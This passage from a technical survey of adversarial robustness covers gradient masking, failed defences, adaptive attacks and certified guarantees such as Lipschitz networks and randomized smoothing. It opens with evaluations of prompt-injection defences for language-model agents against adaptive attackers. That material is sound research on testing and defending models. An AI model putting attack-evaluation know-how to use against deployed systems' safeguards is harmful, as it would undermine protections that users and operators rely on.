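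That comparison used injections that did not adapt to the defence, which favours models trained on similar fixed text. Such tests can be very misleading. In Chen and colleagues' own results, an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, reduced the success of fixed injections on an agent benchmark from 26.9% to 2.2%. Against an adaptive attacker with up to 800 attempts per task, it reduced success only from 81.3% to 78.8%. The embedding-trained models might have done better or worse than the text-trained one under an adaptive attack.

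Chen and colleagues instead trained on text attacks, choosing the strongest of 240 attempts for each example. Their loss, like CAPO's, compares the trained model's response under attack with the original model's response to the clean prompt. On the same agent benchmark, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, and the model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, up from 89.7% before training. They trained this model, Qwen3.6-27B, on attacks saved from an earlier search, and they released those attacks. Embedding perturbations had been attractive because they avoid the computation needed to search for text attacks, but reusing saved attacks also avoids much of it.

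## Apparent robustness that fails under stronger attacks

Meta-SecAlign blocked nearly all fixed prompt injections but failed against an attacker who kept trying. Image defences have a long history of similar failures. Any model can look robust against a weak attack, and sometimes the training itself weakens the attack.

A model masks its gradients if the gradient of the loss near an input is a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, so an attacker who finds them another way will succeed. Developers often cause gradient masking unintentionally.

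### How training can weaken its own attack

Adversarial training lowers the loss at whatever perturbation its attack finds. It can do this by making the network robust throughout the norm ball, or by changing the loss very close to the input so that the attack moves in the wrong direction. The second may take a much smaller change to the network.

For example, let t be the distance moved along one input direction, and suppose the loss rises steadily from 0 at t = −ε to 2 at t = ε. The slope at t = 0 is positive, so the fast gradient sign method moves to t = ε, where the loss reaches its maximum of 2. If a tiny dent in the loss at t = 0 makes the slope there negative, the same attack moves to t = −ε, where the loss is 0. The training estimate of the worst-case loss has then dropped from 2 to 0, but the actual worst-case loss is still 2.

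Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found this problem in real networks in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. One was a version of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained for an earlier paper, using single-step attacks with budgets up to 16/256. The table shows the share of images that this network and an ordinary Inception v3 misclassified, with attacks at a budget of 16/256.

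| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The adversarially trained network made few extra errors against the attack used in training. But perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused more errors than perturbations computed on the network itself. A random step followed by a gradient step also caused more errors than two gradient steps.

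The gradient was larger on average than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10), but the loss curved sharply right next to the image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss in the rest of the ball. On average, a single step reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 19% in the ordinary network.

Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were weak against other networks too. They gave another classifier, Inception v4, an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not want.

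To fix this, they also trained the network on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, which training cannot weaken. This cut the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but it did not make the network robust to direct attacks that began with a random step.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training remained attractive because it takes much less computation than PGD training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, argued that it could work just as well if the step began at a random point in the perturbation ball. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps from each of ten starting points.

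| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best single-step run took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for PGD training, and its robust accuracy came within five points of that of PGD training. The two runs that ended at zero are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training, even on the training images.

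*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone testing with only that attack would have concluded that robustness had roughly doubled.

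They also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball. This similarity is 1 if the loss is linear across the ball. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image was almost unrelated to the gradients around it. Before the collapse, the average loss found by PGD was never more than 5% higher than the average loss found by the single step.

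A random start raised the largest budget at which single-step training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler explanation. Random starts make the perturbations shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. For example, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, clipping leaves a typical shift of about 7/255 per colour value.

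They tested this by training with a step of 7/255 and no random start. Robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts. A step of 8/255, also without a random start, gave 36.35%, even though they stopped training before the collapse.

The collapse happened even in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the similarity between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the problem to particular filters.

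They prevented the collapse by adding a penalty on the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point. Like the local linearity penalties described earlier, this penalty keeps the loss close to linear, but it needs no search. Training with it took about three times as long as plain single-step training, which cancels much of the time saved by using a single step.

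*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure with a different single-step attack and describes it as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training images. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM, a newer method that adds more noise, still fails in the same way at larger perturbation budgets.

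*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) links the collapse in single-step training to training perturbations that fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. With perturbations of up to 16/255, single-step training with random starts collapsed in the ninth pass through the data. Suppressing these failed perturbations prevented the collapse.

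### Adversarial logit pairing

The network can also mask its gradients when training uses an iterative attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a consistency penalty to adversarial training:

adversarial training loss + λ × average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the logits for a clean image and its attacked copy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. The attacks were targeted, meaning each was designed to produce a particular wrong class.

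Kannan and colleagues used attacks of at most ten steps, each changing a pixel by at most 2/255. These attacks could move a pixel by at most 20 levels, but the allowed range was 32 levels wide, so an attack that started near one side could not reach the other. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Their targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

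Plots of the loss explain the gap. Around some images, the penalty had made the loss lower and bumpier, so PGD needed more steps to find a successful attack. Given those steps, it succeeded, and the network was no more robust than an ordinary one. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models, which weakens the comparison.

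*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested the wider family of methods. Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two variants that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two randomly chosen images similar, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. This table gives accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs instead of computing it.

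| Training | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | SPSA, 1 start | PGD, 200 larger steps, 1 start | PGD, 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The variants that needed less compute had almost no real robustness. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led PGD to an adversarial example. SPSA, which estimates the slope from outputs, did not expose the problem. Avoiding exact gradients therefore does not guarantee a good test, since a bumpy loss can also trap attacks that estimate the slope.

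Adversarial logit pairing held up on MNIST. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, longer attacks with more starts reduced a released model's robust accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding the penalty to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy there from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains they saw came from real robustness or from making the search for adversarial examples slightly harder.

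### Warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, kept its reported robustness.

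Some defences processed the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by running the operation normally and replacing it with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Other defences changed the image or the network at random, which made each gradient noisy. Averaging the gradient over many random draws reduced the noise enough for the attack to work. Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest an attack is not working properly.

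| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | Extra steps should help, so the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local maximum |
| A transferred attack beats a direct one | A direct attacker knows more, so the model's own gradients are probably misleading |
| An attack with no size limit sometimes fails | It could replace the whole picture with one from another class |
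| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | Following a useful gradient should work far better than guessing |
| Accuracy stays high as ε grows | A larger ball contains everything in the smaller one, along with more damaging changes |

The adversarially trained Inception network clearly showed the second sign, making more errors on perturbations transferred from other models than on perturbations computed on the network itself. The last sign is easy to check by plotting accuracy against ε. If the curve levels off well above zero, the attack is no longer using the larger perturbations it is allowed.

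A model can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights in amounts learned during training. This defence had passed all five checks even though it masked gradients.

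On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network about six points less robust.

### The 2024 ensemble defence

A more recent defence looked convincing for better reasons. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave a network each image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They had noticed that when an attack fools a network's final layer, the correct class can often still be recovered from its earlier layers, so they attached a classifier to many of the layers and combined the scores with a rule they called CrossMax.

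CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its kth highest score across the layers. This prevents one badly misled layer from deciding the outcome. Without adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and about 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Visual evidence also suggested that the model was robust. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed an image to raise the score of a chosen class, it came to look like that class, as it does with adversarially trained networks. They proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes people can interpret. Gradients could also guide large changes successfully, which seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

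In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and built stronger attacks in stages. Starting from PGD, each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above, except the last row.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
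| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The biggest early drop came from removing CrossMax. Suppose five layers give a class adjusted scores of −1.0, −1.2, −1.3, −1.6 and −2.0, and CrossMax uses the third highest. The gradient then comes only from the layer that scored −1.3. Once that score passes −1.2, a different layer is third and the attacker has to follow a different gradient. If the network averages the layers' scores instead, every layer always contributes to the gradient. Zhang and colleagues attacked this averaged version and then used the same perturbations on the real defence.

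They also showed that an existing test would have caught the weak evaluation. The test retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack can find that example. The original attack succeeded only 60% of the time on this test.

The first version of the re-test also had a serious error. It reported robust accuracy close to zero, but its code ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the perturbation grew to 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, against a limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected attack. They now recommend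 saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

Fort tested a stronger version of the defence with a correctly limited attack and measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, but called this result preliminary. It doesn't contradict the 13.6%, since the models differ and Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images. The 13.6% is less than half the earlier score of 48%, and so is Fort's figure if it is close to 20%.

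Fort also argues that some successful attacks on the defence shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see. A lecture audience shown two attacked images and a short list of classes mostly chose the same wrong answers as the model. Two images are very little evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect in 7.3% of CIFAR-10 test images when they attacked their best network. An effect of that size would explain only a small part of the drop from 61.8% to 10.9%.

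### What an AutoAttack score establishes

AutoAttack had shown that the ensemble defence failed on at least 38% of the CIFAR-10 images, and that finding still holds. For the other 62%, it had shown only that its four attacks did not succeed with standard settings.

The reliability of an AutoAttack score depends on the model. AutoAttack works well on adversarially trained networks with ordinary layers and no randomness, and years of further attacks have changed their scores little. New kinds of defence have not had years of such testing. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need useful gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, is unreliable when the model's output varies at random. Even networks with MeanSparse, which is a small change, lost two to three points under an attack adapted to it.

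The robustness score first reported for a new defence is therefore provisional. Zhang and colleagues used only known techniques, and they argue that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying those techniques thoroughly. Developers could do this themselves before publishing. They could replace each unusual component with a simpler one, craft perturbations against the simplified model and test them on the original. They could also average over any randomness in the defence, and give the attack more steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling.

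For very small networks, researchers can use an exact solver to check how close an attack's estimate of robustness is to the true value. Wong and colleagues did this for MNIST networks with a budget of 0.1. A network trained with single-step attacks had 97.53% accuracy under PGD, and its true robust accuracy was 96.8%. For a PGD-trained network, the figures were 97.66% and 96.7%. PGD overestimated robustness by less than one percentage point in both cases, and single-step training had produced real robustness. At a budget of 0.3, the solver was too slow to finish.

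## Guarantees that can be proved: Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

Exact solvers are practical only for very small networks. A certificate takes less computation because it can fail to cover some robust predictions, as long as it never covers one that isn't robust.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers the whole budget. As *LiST* (2026) explains, robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

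### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the logits are an L-Lipschitz function of the input in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ then moves the vector of logits by at most L‖δ‖₂. By the same reasoning as for stable representations, the gap between any two logits shrinks by at most √2 × L‖δ‖₂. If the margin is m, no other class can overtake the predicted one within a radius of

R = m / (√2 L)

With a margin of 2 and L = 4, the radius is about 0.35. One run of the network gives the margin, so once L is known, the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say in their tutorial on these methods, *Lipschitz Thinking*, that no currently known method gives such a guarantee with less computation.

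Computing the exact Lipschitz constant L is NP-hard, so researchers use upper bounds. The simplest is the product of the layers' own constants, which came to roughly 790,000 for AlexNet. Even ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, which reduces the radius for a margin of 2 to about 0.025. If the network's true constant is 4, the certified radius could be about 14 times larger.

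The product is too large because the layers don't all stretch the same perturbation as much as they can. For example, if one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, together they multiply both numbers by 0.75. The product of their constants is 2.25, three times the true value.

### Networks with a known constant

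One remedy is to build the network from layers for which the product of their Lipschitz constants is an accurate bound. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Orthogonal matrices work well here because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A layer with a constant below 1 could shrink differences between images, and over many layers the margins would shrink too.

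Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal:

- **Penalise departures from orthogonality.** Training adds the squared entries of WᵀW − I to the loss. This pulls W towards an orthogonal matrix but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.
- **Compute W from unconstrained numbers.** For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training can change the angle freely without ever changing the length of a vector.
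- **Update W only along the set of orthogonal matrices.** The optimiser takes each step along this curved set instead of in a straight line that would leave it.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the last approach to train their LipNeXt networks, which have up to two billion parameters. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions, shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

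Transformers are harder to constrain because standard attention multiplies the input by itself. Its sensitivity therefore grows with the size of the input, and it has no global Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed modified versions of attention that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Even with a known Lipschitz constant L, a network needs a large margin m relative to L to have a large certified radius. Dividing all the logits by ten divides both m and L by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network whose constant is 1 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which implies a margin of only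 0.34.

To encourage large margins, training can subtract √2 Lε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy loss. The original logit then has to exceed every other class's logit by at least that amount for the image to be classified correctly during training. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the amount subtracted is about 0.71.

### Why a penalty proves nothing by itself

Training can also penalise strong responses to small input changes, without changing the architecture. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) did this for a classifier that compares an encoder's representation of an image with a stored example of each class. They proved that if the encoder is L-Lipschitz around an input, and the predicted class stays the same under any shift of size up to ε in the representation, then it also stays the same under any input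 change of size up to ε/L.

To keep L small, they drew one noisy copy x′ of each training image x and penalised

max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² − L²‖x′ − x‖²)

On MNIST, the model trained with the penalty kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.20. All the models trained without it essentially collapsed at that budget. Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical rather than certified, because the penalty checks the Lipschitz condition only at sampled points.

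Random sampling can greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. The earlier linear score, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, has a true constant of 0.55 in the ℓ2 norm, but a random perturbation of length 1 typically changes the score by only 0.01. If the target for L were 0.05, a random copy would almost never violate it, and the penalty would stay near zero although the true constant is 11 times the target. Penalties on the Jacobian at the training points give no certificate either, because the slope may be larger elsewhere.

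In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) penalise the square of a proven upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant during training. The bound they have at the end of training holds for every input. They compute it with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. It accounts for how the layers interact, so it can be tighter than the product of the layers' separate bounds, though it may still exceed the true constant. Their method applies only to networks with one hidden layer, and they tested it on regression tasks.

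### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f and needs no bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use f to define a new classifier, g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in x and returns the class that f is most likely to predict for the noisy input.

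Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The prediction of g cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the distribution lies below that point. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

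The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. In the example, 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, so the boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x. If an attacker moves x towards the boundary by a distance t, the probability of the original class falls to Φ(1.28 − t/σ), which is 75% at t = 0.3 and 50% at t = 0.64. For any other classifier with the same starting probabilities, the original class keeps at least as much probability, so g still returns that class anywhere inside the radius.

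Randomized smoothing also provides a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues explain that if p(x) is the probability of a class under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however sharply the original network's output changes. The gap between two such scores can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. In the example, the gap is 2.56 and 2/σ is 4, so dividing the gap by 2/σ again gives a certified radius of 0.64.

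### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many belong to that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Assign all the remaining probability to a single rival.
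4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class with radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose 90% of the copies belong to the top class and σ is 0.5. With 100,000 samples, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 we would get if we knew the 90% exactly. With 1,000 samples, the radius falls to about 0.55.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, so the radius is at most about 3.8σ. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 images could include about ten false certificates.

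Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card to certify one ImageNet picture. Predicting a class without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. But a perturbation inside the certified radius can bring the two leading classes close to a tie, and the prediction procedure may then abstain even though the true prediction of the smoothed classifier g hasn't changed.

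The original network must also be accurate on very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise. Carlini, Tramèr and others later removed the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. The first three rows of this table show that method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, as measured in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

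| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. The zeros come from the limit that sampling places on the certified radius, which is about 3.2σ for the 10,000 samples that Sun and colleagues used.

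The last row shows Sun and colleagues' own method, in which a second smoothed network picks the noise level for each image. The certificate holds only where that choice stays the same, so its radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. No fixed noise level does well at both small and large radii. This method comes within 12 percentage points of the best fixed level at a radius of 0.5 and still certifies some images at 1.75. However, they had fine-tuned the classifier for this method, unlike the classifiers in the other rows. Without fine-tuning, it certified 4.73% of images at a radius of 1.75, less than fixed noise of 1.0 did. Each certificate took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

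### Converting the radius for large images

An ℓ∞ attacker with budget r can change all d input numbers by r, giving a perturbation of ℓ2 length r√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so the radius of 0.64 in the example covers an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0017, or about 0.4/255. This is roughly a tenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

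This radius R is the largest we can prove from the probabilities at x alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier has the same probabilities at x but a different smoothed prediction after the perturbation. Certifying any perturbation outside this ℓ2 ball would require some other fact about the network.

Using more noise doesn't easily solve the problem either. Certifying 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm on these images requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 1.6 even if the classifier gave every noisy copy the same class. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the typical noise would be larger than the difference between black and white.

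Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. If the small image is still recognisable, the large one can tolerate four times as much noise as the small one and have four times the ℓ2 radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

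### Interval bounds

Interval bound training works directly with the ℓ∞ norm. It starts with the range of values that each input number can take, such as its original value plus or minus ε, and works out a range for every unit in the next layer. If a unit's inputs have half-widths r_i and weights w_i, its output before the activation function has a half-width of

Σ |w_i| r_i

A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero, and the calculation continues to the logits. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible logit for the predicted class is above the highest possible logit for every other class.

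Training computes the loss using the lowest value in the correct class's range and the highest value in each other class's range. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it limits the loss everywhere in the ball.

For a single linear layer, the half-width of the output interval is ε‖w‖₁, which is exactly the largest change an attacker can cause. The bounds are looser for deeper networks because the method treats each unit's range as independent. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and two hidden units both compute ReLU(x + 1). Each unit ranges from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives their difference a range from −2 to 2, even though it is always zero. These errors grow over many layers, so training has to restrain the weights to keep the ranges narrow.

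In 2019, Cohen and colleagues noted that no method that bounds activations layer by layer had been shown to work on ImageNet. They found that smoothing outperformed a related method based on a relaxed optimisation problem at all but the smallest radii. They attributed this to the older method's heavy constraints, which had driven many of the network's weights to zero.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

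The next table gives recent certified accuracies in the ℓ2 norm. The LipNeXt results are from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's largest networks, and the smoothing results are from Sun and colleagues' tests of the diffusion method with a fixed noise level.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% |
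| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

On ImageNet at a radius of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% at that radius with smoothing in 2019. Smoothing can use powerful pretrained networks, including transformers, while a Lipschitz network has to satisfy its constraints in every layer. But LipNeXt certifies an image after one run instead of 10,000, and its certificates have no sampling error. Hu and colleagues also note that smoothing requires so much computation that most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer.

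Robust accuracy measured under attack is higher than certified accuracy. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, smoothing certifies 57.0% of images, whereas the 20 robust models in Bunzel's collection average 76.4% accuracy under attack. Because the networks differ, this 19-point gap doesn't measure how conservative the certificate is. Part of the gap arises because the smoothed classifier is about five points less accurate on clean images.

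The gap is much wider at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Covering that budget on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.83% of images at 1.75, while the best adversarially trained network classifies 73.71% correctly under attack. Smoothing is not designed for this norm, so a method that bounds ℓ∞ changes directly might certify more.

A classifier that always predicts the same class would have 10% certified accuracy at every radius, which is higher than the 8.83%. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

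### What a certificate assumes

A certificate is valid only if the Lipschitz bound used to compute it is valid. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. For the earlier matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, starting with equal amounts of both, the first estimate is 2.24 and the next is 2.98. Stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Other methods avoid this error by approaching the constant from above.

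Mistakes in the software can have the same effect. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the reference code for a well-known certified defence. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius for an even larger share. Rounding matters too, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic. LipNeXt trains at reduced precision, so its guarantee depends on how well the arithmetic preserves the constraints.

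A certified radius also applies to only one input. A certified accuracy of 57% on a test set doesn't determine whether the next image will have a certificate, so the system has to compute a new certificate for each image. The image it receives may already contain an attacker's changes. But if those changes have size at most ε and the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, the original image lies within that radius and must have the same predicted class.

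The certificate covers only changes within the stated norm and budget. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each, but it doesn't cover most small rotations or shifts of the whole picture. Certificates can also use distances other than norms. Brau and colleagues cite a Lipschitz certificate for text classifiers that covers a given number of edits.

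A certificate proves that the model's prediction is the same throughout a ball around the input, which is desirable only if the true label is also the same throughout the ball. A model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a large certified radius, and it is then provably wrong about every image within that radius that has the same true label. If the model is right about the original image but the ball contains an image that people would label differently, the model is provably too invariant, because it gives both images the same label. Some certified models do disagree with people for this reason.

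## The cost in accuracy, data and model size

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks do. For example, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by 8 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether better training could prevent this loss or the data make it unavoidable.

### A task that forces a choice

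Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

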